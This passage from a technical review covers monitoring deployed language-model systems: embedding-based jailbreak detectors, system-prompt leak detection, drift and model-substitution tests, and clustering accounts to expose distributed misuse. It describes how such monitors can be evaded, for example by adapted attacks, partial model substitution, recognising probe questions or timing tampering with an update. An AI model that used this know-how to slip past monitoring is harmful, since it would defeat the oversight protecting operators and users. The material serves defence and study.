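| TomGibbs | Prompts | 95.3% | 89.7% |
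| BeaverTailsQA | Question and answer joined together | 82.2% | 80.5% |

Fine-tuning raised JDPI's accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points, so prototypes built on an off-the-shelf embedding model would have done much worse. JDPI also beat Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on all four datasets, but Llama Guard had not been trained on them.

The main advantage Qiu and Li claim for JDPI is that it needs fewer labels. On BeaverTailsQA, it used 15,846 labelled examples, and the classifier used a further 36,000. However, they did not fit a classifier to the smaller set, so the classifier may not have needed the extra labels. Few operators will have thousands of confirmed incidents to use with either method.

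After five rounds of extra training to sort harmful examples into tighter subgroups, JDPI's AUROC for detecting harmful examples fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTailsQA. Training an embedding model to distinguish phishing from malware could similarly make it worse at telling either from harmless text.

Qiu and Li also replayed TomGibbs conversations one user turn at a time, using thresholds chosen for complete prompts. The classifier flagged every conversation, including the harmless ones. JDPI, when given all the user's turns so far, missed 4% of harmful conversations and flagged 22% of harmless ones. Prototypes may not explain JDPI's better result, because the classifier had done better than JDPI at an earlier stage of training (87.6% accuracy compared with 83.5%). Both results suggest that a threshold chosen for complete texts may be unreliable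 on partial ones.

### How much the BeaverTailsQA result says about responses

BeaverTailsQA is the only one of the four datasets that includes a model's answers. Qiu and Li embedded each question and answer as a single text, because the label depends on both. JDPI missed 23% of harmful pairs and flagged 15% of harmless ones. Qiu and Li did not test questions or answers alone, so the result doesn't show how much the answers contributed.

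The questions may have contributed a lot to the detection results on BeaverTailsQA, where the same question can appear with several answers. Qiu and Li kept related conversations together when they split TomGibbs into training and test data, but they describe no such precaution for BeaverTailsQA. Some of its test questions could therefore also have appeared in the training data.

Few studies embed the response alone, and fewer also test how well a detector does with the prompt alone. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, did both with four embedding models. Comparing only the prompts from the full BeaverTails collection with a safe and an unsafe prototype gave an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.73. The same method gave 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection with human labels. A detector can evidently do fairly well on such data without using the responses.

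To remove this advantage, Kadadekar kept only prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, then embedded the responses alone. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four embedding models.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average safe response | 0.51–0.55 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Length of the response, without embeddings | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Safe average compared with unsafe average | 0.59–0.62 | 0.67–0.74 |
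| Logistic regression | 0.63–0.70 | 0.73–0.84 |

The first row uses the scoring rule from Zanbaghi and colleagues' backdoor study, which needs no harmful examples. The rule performed close to chance here because safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt share a topic. The average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses had a cosine similarity of at least 0.947 with every embedding model. Labelled unsafe responses helped considerably, and most of the benefit required only a modest number of them (105 for BeaverTails and 634 for PKU-SafeRLHF).

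Even so, the comparison of averages would not work as an alarm. With a threshold set to catch about 95% of unsafe responses, it flagged 74% to 85% of safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF and over 90% on BeaverTails. Kadadekar describes these scores as diagnostics rather than filters.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested safety classifiers that read text directly, giving them either the prompt alone or the prompt and the response. After fine-tuning, the prompt alone provided a useful signal, and adding the response raised the classifiers' precision to between 0.58 and 0.64. This supports giving a monitor both texts, although the paper did not test embeddings.

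*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) embedded responses. Safe and unsafe responses were usually further apart than two safe or two unsafe ones, which encouraged the researchers to build an output classifier. But with one type of jailbreak, safe and unsafe responses moved closer together for most models, which would make an attack harder to detect.

### A classifier trained on response embeddings

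The most detailed test of a trained response classifier comes from outside security. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers eight model behaviours that could contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or encouraging users to replace human relationships. Only one of them, helping a user violate someone else's privacy, resembles a security incident.

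The Microsoft team generated 47,062 responses with several language models and had other models label them. They embedded each response with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and trained a separate logistic regression for each behaviour. They tested the classifiers on responses that a person had labelled, and compared them with a language model that judged the text directly. They also tested a cascade, in which that model judged only the responses that a classifier had flagged at a sensitive threshold.

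| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 76% | 74% |
| Language model judge | 80% | 78% |
| Cascade | 86% | 76% |

The cascade needed 73% fewer judge calls than the judge alone. A larger neural network ranked responses no better than logistic regression.

The embedding classifier was less precise on real conversations. About 66% of its flags were correct on a public set of conversations involving delusions, and 38% on conversations with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot. The cascade's precision was 97% and 76%, respectively. The second pair of estimates comes from only 100 manually checked flags, and neither dataset had the labels needed to measure recall.

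On WildChat, a broad collection of real chatbot conversations, the cascade reduced judge calls by 97%. The reported flag rates were 1.5% of responses for the cascade and 0.4% for the judge alone. A cascade that flags a response only when the judge agrees should not flag more than the judge alone, apart from random variation between runs, so one of these figures may be wrong.

For a security team, using embeddings to choose which responses a slower monitor reads seems more promising than using them to make the final decision. This two-stage system still misses any incident that the embedding stage filters out.

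### Detecting leaks by similarity

A monitor can also compare responses with text that should stay secret, such as a system prompt or an internal report. It splits the document into chunks $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and the response into chunks $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and takes the highest similarity between any two:

$$L = \max_{i,j} \cos(x_i, c_j)$$

A high similarity value suggests that the response repeats or paraphrases part of the document. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) defines system prompt leakage to include word-for-word copies, near copies and text with the same meaning. *The Model's Tell* (2026) tests word-for-word and semantic leakage separately. Similarity is most useful for finding semantic leaks, because a text search can't find a sentence that the model has completely reworded.

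Normal responses often resemble the system prompt. For example, if the prompt contains the instruction "Tell customers that refunds take 14 days", an assistant that repeats this to a customer is behaving correctly. The operator should therefore leave such public information out of the comparison and set the threshold using ordinary responses from the same assistant.

A leak can also build up over several responses. If a system prompt has 20 confidential instructions and each of ten responses paraphrases a different two, the responses together reveal all 20, even though each reveals little. A monitor could record which chunks have had a close match during the session and raise an alert when the total passes a limit.

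Exact matching is better for short secrets, such as the password in the printer guide. A text search for "maple-4471" finds that password and ignores "maple-4472". For long passages, searching for shared runs of, say, eight words would find copies even if the model changed a few words between those runs.

Exact matching is more reliable if the operator adds a random marker string to the confidential text and searches every response for it. A string of 16 random hexadecimal characters has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. If a service produced a million 2,000-character responses a day, the chance of the string appearing by accident on any given day would be roughly one in ten billion. But the search detects a leak only if the model copies the part of the text that contains the marker, so it would miss a paraphrased leak.

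No published study appears to compare response similarity with exact matching or planted markers on the same leaks. The case for exact matching rests on how the methods work and on the tests in which changing details barely affected the embeddings.

### When attacks change

Past incidents become a poorer guide to new ones as attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat users. The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by sampling from 76 known templates according to their popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website and adding a harmful request to each.

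Their main detector was a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters that read prompts, so it did not use response embeddings. A version trained on the first month of data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but its miss rate rose to 5.5% over the following nine months.

The researchers then used each week's detector to label the new prompts, and trained the next week's detector on everything collected so far. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this weekly retraining raised average recall from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same as retraining with correct labels for every prompt. The templates recurred for months, which probably made it easier for the detector to label new data correctly.

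In another version, more relevant to embedding monitors, the researchers froze the Llama model and trained only a small classifier on top of it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier's recall was 96.4% without retraining, 95.6% after retraining on its own labels and 99.9% after retraining on correct labels. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results suggest that a classifier on frozen embeddings may need people to label some of the new data.

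Piet and colleagues also used responses, in a system they call active monitoring:

1. A moderation tool checks whether the response to a prompt is harmful.
2. If it is, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the user's request.
3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten known harmful requests and sends them to a small language model.
4. It raises an alert if the new responses contain at least five different types of harm.

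At a false positive rate of 1%, this system caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. On two kinds of automatically generated attack absent from the dataset, it caught 51% and 79% of the attacks that had produced harmful responses, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. The effects of an attack may therefore be easier to recognise than its wording, which is a good reason to monitor responses. However, the system tests responses for harmful content without embedding them, and its extra queries require more computation than a similarity search.

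An operator with only a few incidents could generate variations of them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write 1,000 prompts in the style of each observed type of jailbreak, then trained several defences on them. Logistic regression on prompt embeddings blocked some new variants, but its performance fell more on unfamiliar variants than a fine-tuned safety model's did.

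Later studies found similar problems when they tested a detector on a different dataset. JDPI's accuracy on BeaverTailsQA was 61% when Qiu and Li trained it on WildJailbreak and 80.5% when they trained it on BeaverTailsQA itself. Flagging every pair would have been 55% accurate. Across all 12 combinations of datasets, JDPI averaged 72% and the classifier 70%. In Kadadekar's tests on responses, comparing safe and unsafe averages gave AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.70 on a new collection.

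People who know about an embedding-based filter can also evade it. Galinkin and Sablotny cite earlier machine learning research in which adapted attacks broke every defence tested.

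## Testing whether a stream of responses has changed

An attacker who alters a deployed system can change thousands of responses without making any of them unusual. Suppose a coding assistant recommends a software library in 10% of its responses, and the attacker edits the system prompt to raise the share to 15%. Over 2,000 responses, the number that recommend the library rises from about 200 to about 300, and chance would rarely move it by more than 30. A monitor can detect the edit by comparing responses from before and after it.

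Replacing the model can have the same effect, and so can planting documents in a retrieval index to tilt answers about one product towards a particular seller. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt because of rogue employees or bad updates. It also cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

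### Comparing averages

The simplest test averages the response embeddings in the baseline, averages the new ones and measures the distance between the two averages:

$$\Delta = \lVert \bar{u} - \bar{v} \rVert$$

Two groups of responses almost never have exactly the same average, even when nothing has changed. For $n$ baseline vectors and $m$ new ones, all of length 1 and drawn independently from one distribution with mean $c$, the expected squared distance is

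$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] = \big(1 - \lVert c\rVert^2\big)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

For the assistant with five topics in the earlier calculation, $\lVert c\rVert^2$ was 0.28. Chance alone then gives a typical distance of about 0.04 with 1,000 responses in each group, and 0.12 with 100. A distance of 0.08 would therefore be good evidence of a change with 1,000 responses per group, but no evidence with 100.

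Comparing averages can also miss a change completely. Suppose half the baseline responses have the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and half have (0.8, −0.6, 0), while the new responses are split evenly between (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). Both groups average (0.8, 0, 0), so $\Delta$ is zero even though no new response has the same vector as a baseline response.

### Counting responses in bins

A monitor can instead count how many responses fall in each region of the vector space. Gupta and colleagues describe a procedure for doing this:

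1. Group the baseline embeddings into $k$ clusters with k-means and keep the centroids.
2. Record the share of baseline texts in each cluster.
3. Assign each new text to the nearest of those centroids and record the new shares.
4. Measure the difference between the two sets of shares.

For the last step they use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when the two groups have no cluster in common. If $P$ holds the baseline shares and $Q$ the new ones,

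$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

Suppose someone weakens the refusal instructions in the delivery company's assistant so that it helps with account requests it used to refuse. The shares in this example are invented.

| Cluster | Baseline ($P$) | New ($Q$) | Midpoint ($M$) |
|---|---|---|---|
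| Parcel tracking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Account help | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Refusals | 20% | 10% | 15% |

Parcel tracking contributes nothing, because its share is the same in both groups. The sum for $P$ is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.35) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.15), or about 0.016. The sum for $Q$ is about 0.019, and the divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.017.

That is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but its statistical significance depends on the number of responses. If each column describes 1,000 responses, a chi-squared test on the counts gives a probability of less than one in a billion that a difference this large would arise by chance. If each column describes 100 responses, the probability is about 9%, and the operator should probably wait for more data.

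Comparing the share of responses in each bin misses changes within a bin. If the assistant starts recommending a dishonest courier in its tracking answers, those answers may stay in the tracking cluster, leaving the shares unchanged.

### The 2023 tests of drift in text embeddings

Gupta and colleagues published their study in December 2023, and its embedding models are now old. They created drift in newsgroup posts and online comments by changing how often certain categories appeared, such as posts about science. For food reviews, they used 2006 and 2007 as the baseline and measured the actual drift in later years.

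The study compared six ways of turning text into vectors. Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI models, Ada-001 and Ada-002, were all sensitive to drift, and none of the three was consistently the best. Word2Vec, an older method similar to GloVe, did poorly. BERT and TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, worked well in some tests and badly in others. Adding clusters made the measurement more sensitive, but the gains became small between six and ten clusters. The tests used broad changes of topic, so detecting a narrow incident might require many more clusters.

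The method also ran for 18 months in a commercial monitoring platform. In one live deployment, it tracked what people typed into the search bar of an online design service. The system compared 1.3 million queries with a baseline of 500,000 earlier ones and calculated one drift value a day. In the fifth week the value rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, and it happened because the company's data pipeline had changed how it handled them. This shows that the method can find a real change in production, although this change was in user queries rather than model responses. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the deployment.

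### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no bins. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two responses are, and compares the similarity within each group with the similarity between groups:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are baseline responses, and $y$ and $y'$ are new ones. If nothing has changed, a new response is on average as similar to a baseline response as to another new one, and the result is zero.

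The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. If $k$ is the dot product of two embeddings, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is exactly the squared distance between the averages, so it misses the same changes as $\Delta$. A Gaussian kernel gives a high score only to vectors that are close together:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $2\sigma^2 = 1$, the two groups that shared the average (0.8, 0, 0) have a mean similarity of 0.62 within each group and 0.49 between them. $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is then 0.62 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.26, which reveals a difference that comparing the averages missed.

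A permutation test shows whether a value like this could be due to chance:

1. Calculate $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ for the baseline and the new responses.
2. Pool all the responses, shuffle them and divide them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ for the shuffled groups, and repeat this 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles whose value was at least as large as the real one, add one and divide by 1,000.

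The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. If three shuffles match or exceed the real value, the p-value is 0.004. Responses from the same session tend to resemble each other, so shuffling them individually would make the p-value too small. The monitor should shuffle whole sessions instead.

### Testing whether an API serves the right model

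Companies often use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to a provider. The provider could save money by quietly substituting a smaller model or by quantising the requested one (storing its weights at lower precision). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to compare an API's responses with those of a trusted reference copy.

In their main laboratory tests, they used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a short Wikipedia extract. They drew 250 responses of up to 50 tokens from each version of a model. Their best kernel counted the positions at which two responses to the same prompt had the same token, and gave pairs from different prompts a score of zero. It did not use embeddings. The table shows the test's power, which is the share of trials in which it detected the change. A watermark is a statistical pattern added to a model's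 word choices so that its text can later be recognised.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The paper's headline figure is a median power of 77.4%, but power depends on the model. The test could hardly detect either form of quantisation in Gemma 2. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data were code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

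Commercial APIs often return plain text instead of tokens, so Gao and colleagues also compared responses character by character. This lowered the test's power to detect watermarks in Llama 3 8B from 100% to 62%, and collecting five times as many responses raised it back to 100%. Replacing one model with another was much easier to detect, with 100% power for every pair they tried except pairs within the Llama family.

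In summer 2024, they tested 31 endpoints (addresses where providers serve particular models) run by nine companies. Most audits cost well under a dollar. Eleven endpoints served responses that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, and eight of these were run by Amazon Bedrock or Perplexity. Responses from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All four endpoints from Together AI passed. They disclose that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded that company.

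A provider can hide a substitution by applying it to only some requests. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of responses comes from another model, the difference between the two distributions shrinks by a factor of $\varepsilon$, and

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{partial}} = \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{full}}$$

At 20% substitution, 4% of the signal remains, so the auditor would need roughly 25 times as many responses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test was no better than chance in an experiment at this rate. The same calculation applies if an attacker compromises one server out of five.

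*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on two sets of questions, and a separate fingerprinting method supported this result. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify the service, because the test covers only the sampled responses.

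### Cheaper tests and the case for embeddings

Later methods cost less because they generate only one token per request. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the log probabilities that the model assigns to its most likely next tokens. They average these over several requests and use a permutation test to compare the averages with earlier ones. On 290 slightly modified models, their method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

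They also checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. On 14 endpoints from the provider Fireworks, for example, they found nine likely changes in a combined 4.1 years of tracking. The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues uses only a model's text output. Temperature controls how random that output is. When it is near zero, the model nearly always picks its most likely token, so a small change to its weights usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can make the model pick the same one every time. The method finds prompts with these near-ties by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It sends the same prompts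 again later and compares the answers. Chauvin and colleagues report that this costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, and they ran it on 131 endpoints.

None of these tests uses response embeddings. The kernels that Gao and colleagues describe all work on tokens or characters, and apparently no one has published a comparison between an embedding kernel and the token-matching one. More elaborate kernels did not always help. One based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, detected the watermark in Llama 3 8B only 14% of the time.

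Embeddings would probably be worse than token matching at detecting quantisation and watermarks, which can change a response's wording while leaving its meaning intact. But they can compare responses to different prompts. This is useful in customer traffic, where few prompts repeat exactly and token matching has almost nothing to compare. An operator could reasonably check the model with a one-token test and use response embeddings to check whether the application's answers have changed in meaning.

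### Sending the same questions every day

When customer traffic drifts, either the system or its users may have changed. An operator can tell these apart by sending a fixed set of probe questions at regular intervals and comparing the new answers with stored ones. The probes are separate requests, unlike the canary questions of Zanbaghi and colleagues, which are inserted into users' prompts.

| Probe answers | Customer traffic | Likely explanation |
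|---|---|---|
| Same | Changed | Customers are asking different things, or the probes missed the change |
| Changed | Changed | Someone has changed the model, system prompt or retrieved documents |
| Changed | Same | The change is small, or affects topics that customers rarely raise |

The probes have to go through the whole application, because probes sent straight to the model can't reveal an altered system prompt or a poisoned retrieval index. A probe will reveal a poisoned index only if its question retrieves a planted document, so the set should include questions about payments, account access and anything else an attacker would want to influence. It should also include a few requests that the assistant should refuse.

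One response per prompt isn't enough to detect a change, because responses vary even when nothing has changed. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) cites an earlier study by his research group that found an average cosine similarity of only 0.54 between response embeddings from repeated runs of the same prompt. In his simulations, five runs per prompt detected a large difference 15% to 19% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs.

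These figures are a rough guide at best. The simulations cover how many brands a model recommends rather than embeddings, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method. He corrected an earlier version of the paper because some of its results came from synthetic data. He recommends running a pilot first and using the variation in its results to calculate the number of runs needed, which is sensible for any application.

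Asking each of 25 questions 20 times a day would produce 500 responses. If each response had 300 tokens, the daily output would cost about $1.80 at $12 per million tokens, the price that the 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues uses for GPT-4.1.

A dishonest provider could recognise the probes and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore proposes a test whose prompts look like ordinary traffic. The test needs a full local copy of the claimed model, so it cannot be used on closed models. Regularly rewording the probes would also make them harder to recognise, but each time the operator would have to collect new reference answers from a version of the model it trusts.

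### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test with a 5% false positive rate is wrong once in 20 uses on an unchanged system. If a monitor runs it every day and the results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year. The operator could divide the 1% by the 8,760 hours in a year, but a permutation test would then need about 876,000 shuffles to produce a small enough p-value, and the test would miss many real changes.

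Treating each day separately also wastes information. Ten slightly strange days in a row are better evidence of a change than one moderately strange day. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. For a daily drift score $z_t$, scaled so that normal days have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The constant $k$ lets ordinary variation drain away, and the maximum stops a long quiet period from building up credit that would delay a later alarm.

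Suppose $k$ is 0.5, $h$ is 4, and the scores over six days are 1.2, 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.6. The sums are 0.7, 0.6, 1.7, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.2, so the alarm comes on the sixth day. No daily score is above 2, so a rule that required a single score of 3 would not raise an alarm.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases the delay. For independent, normally distributed scores, a standard approximation gives these averages for CUSUM with $k$ = 0.5:

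| Rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, $h$ = 3 | 119 | 6 |
| CUSUM, $h$ = 4 | 338 | 8 |
| CUSUM, $h$ = 5 | 938 | 10 |
| Any single day above 3 | 741 | 44 |

CUSUM with a threshold of 5 raises fewer false alarms than the single-day rule and detects the shift more than a month sooner. The single-day rule would detect a sudden, very large change faster, so a monitor could run both.

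Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitors should treat a deployed model's interactions as a dependent process, because users react to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts. One busy customer can raise the drift score for several days in a row, and CUSUM would then produce more false alarms than the table predicts. An operator can allow for this by replaying several months of harmless traffic and choosing $h$ from the results. Xie's paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so it doesn't show how well such alarms work on language models.

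### Testing for harm with a few labels

CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Some sequential tests instead limit the probability of ever raising one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with this guarantee that measures errors directly rather than looking for any change.

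One method combines a few correct labels with many labels from another model. Suppose a judge model marks 8% of 1,500 new responses as policy violations. Staff check 100 further responses and mark five as violations, while the judge marks nine. The judge overestimates by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 4% = 4%.

The monitor averages these estimates over all the time since it started. It then calculates a lower bound $L_t$ on the true average error rate and compares it with an upper bound $U_0$ on the rate before deployment:

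$$\text{raise an alarm if } L_t > U_0 + \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. The bound accounts for repeated checking, so the monitor can check the result after every step without exceeding its limit on false alarms. By default, the experiments allowed a 25% probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for a security team.

In a laboratory test on question answering, the monitor received one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. Zhang, Cai and colleagues made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the labelled answers. With a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, it came at about step 450.

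These delays could be too long for a security incident. Averaging over the whole deployment also makes a late attack harder to detect. If a monitor has run for 1,000 normal steps, and violations then rise by 10 percentage points with a tolerance of 5, the true average takes another 1,000 steps to reach the limit. The method can also miss rare incidents, because a rise from one violation in 10,000 responses to one in 1,000 would never reach a tolerance of one percentage point. It suits a persistent and fairly common failure, such as an assistant that has largely stopped refusing. The method measures labelled errors and does not use embeddings, but an embedding classifier could replace the judge, since the guarantee doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy.

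### What a drift alarm leaves open

An alarm means that two groups of responses probably differ, but it doesn't identify the cause. A postal strike or a new business customer could change what the delivery assistant talks about, just as the credit card launch did for the bank's assistant. Xie lists several possible causes of drift, including hostile use and changes in prompts, users, retrieved documents and model versions. Żatuchin adds that a provider can modify its infrastructure without changing the model's version number.

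The change may be an improvement. In tests by Gao and colleagues, Amazon's endpoint for Llama 3 8B was one of the eleven that differed from Meta's weights, but it solved 19% of a set of coding problems, while the full-precision reference solved 17%.

An analyst needs more than the drift value to find the cause. Users of the system from Gupta and colleagues wanted to know what each cluster meant, so the developers added example texts and a list of distinctive words for each one. An analyst can read examples from the cluster that grew most, check the probe answers, and look for a deployment or news event at the time the drift began. Logs from the rest of the application can also help, since the fault may be in the retrieval index or a tool. Naveed and colleagues found that none of the 94 sources in their review covered an entire production system, and this gap makes it harder to trace a problem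 from one component to another.

An attacker who knows the release schedule could alter the system prompt on the day of a planned update, and staff might attribute all the drift to the update. To guard against this, the operator can run the probe questions along with old prompts when it tests a new version before release, and record the answers. If the live system's answers then differ from the recorded ones, the approved update alone can't explain the change.

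## Grouping responses across accounts and sessions

A monitor can look for responses that belong together even though they went to different accounts or came at different points in a session. This may reveal attacks that drift tests and anomaly scores miss. Drift tests look for a change in a system's traffic as a whole, and many attacks are too small to cause one. If 20 accounts working together each receive one response on a day with a million responses, those responses make up 0.002% of the traffic. Anomaly scores may miss the attack too, because each of the 20 responses can be ordinary on its own.

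### Clustering step by step

Suppose a fraudster controls 20 accounts on a general-purpose assistant. He plans to text people about an unpaid parcel fee to collect their card details. Each account requests one part of the operation, and every part has legitimate uses.

| Accounts | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| 8 | A text message asking a customer to pay a small delivery fee |
| 5 | A payment page |
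| 4 | A script that sends text messages in bulk |
| 3 | A database for storing customers' orders |

K-means would group these responses with the rest of the day's traffic as follows:

1. Choose the number of clusters, $k$, and pick $k$ response embeddings as the starting centroids.
2. Assign every response to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the responses assigned to it.
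4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no response changes cluster.

The algorithm tries to minimise the total squared distance between the responses $x_i$ and the centroids $c_{a(i)}$ of their clusters:

$$J = \sum_i \lVert x_i - c_{a(i)} \rVert^2$$

Neither step can increase $J$, so the process eventually stops, but different starting centroids can lead to different clusters. K-means also puts every response in some cluster. With 100,000 responses and 100 clusters, the average cluster has 1,000 members, and the eight fee messages would probably end up in a cluster of legitimate customer notices. An analyst who read ten random examples from a cluster of that size would have about an 8% chance of seeing any of them.

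Density clustering looks for places where responses are packed closely together, and it can leave the others out. DBSCAN, a common version, works like this:

1. Choose a radius and a minimum number of responses.
2. Call a response a core point if at least that many responses, including itself, lie within the radius.
3. Put core points within the radius of each other in the same cluster.
4. Add any other response that lies within the radius of a core point.
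5. Label the remaining responses as noise.

If the eight fee messages all have cosine similarities above 0.95 with each other, and no other response is that close to them, a radius of 0.05 in cosine distance and a minimum of five responses would isolate them as a cluster. The payment pages might vary too much to form one. A larger radius could group them, but it could also connect the fee messages to legitimate delivery notices through a chain of other responses.

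### Why one operation spreads over several clusters

Even a good clustering algorithm would probably not put all 20 accounts together, because they asked for different things. To see why, suppose each response embedding combines a direction $t$ for the task and a direction $p$ for the project it serves, and that different tasks and projects are all at right angles:

$$x = \sqrt{a}\,t + \sqrt{1-a}\,p$$

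Two responses have a cosine similarity of $a$ if they perform the same task for different projects, and $1-a$ if they perform different tasks for the same project. If $a$ is 0.8, the fraudster's payment page has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with an honest shop's payment page but only 0.2 with his own text messages.

A monitor could instead embed a description of what each conversation seems to be for. If that lowered $a$ to 0.3, responses from the same operation would have a cosine of 0.7, and responses that only shared a task would have a cosine of 0.3. But a description can mention the operation only if it is evident from the conversation, and it may not be when a user asks for a bulk-messaging script.

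### Linking accounts through near-duplicates

A monitor can also search directly for pairs of nearly identical responses that went to different accounts. A million responses form about 500 billion pairs, so the monitor would need approximate search.

One shared answer is weak evidence that accounts are linked. Suppose 10,000 accounts are active and 1% of them receive the same answer about refunds. Those 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs, probably all innocent. If an unrelated answer also goes to 1% of accounts, only about one account would receive both by chance, so 15 accounts that received both would deserve a closer look. But people who ask about refunds also ask about returns, so an operator would have to learn from normal traffic which answers usually occur together.

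Searching only the responses can miss accounts that send identical prompts. Żatuchin cites an average cosine similarity of 0.54 between responses from repeated runs of one prompt, which is far below any threshold for near-duplicates. The monitor should therefore search the prompts as well.

Finding linked accounts doesn't establish that they are doing anything wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 characters on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had been told that everyone on the apps was human. The evidence of fraud was in how the studio advertised the service. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. Clustering might well group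 these conversations together, but it could also group them with conversations from honest companion apps.

### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a clustering system that Anthropic runs on real conversations with Claude. It has five stages:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants the assistant to perform. Anthropic calls such attributes facets. Software calculates some of them directly, such as the number of turns.
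2. An embedding model converts one of the written facets into a vector, and k-means groups the vectors.
3. A language model reads a sample of conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
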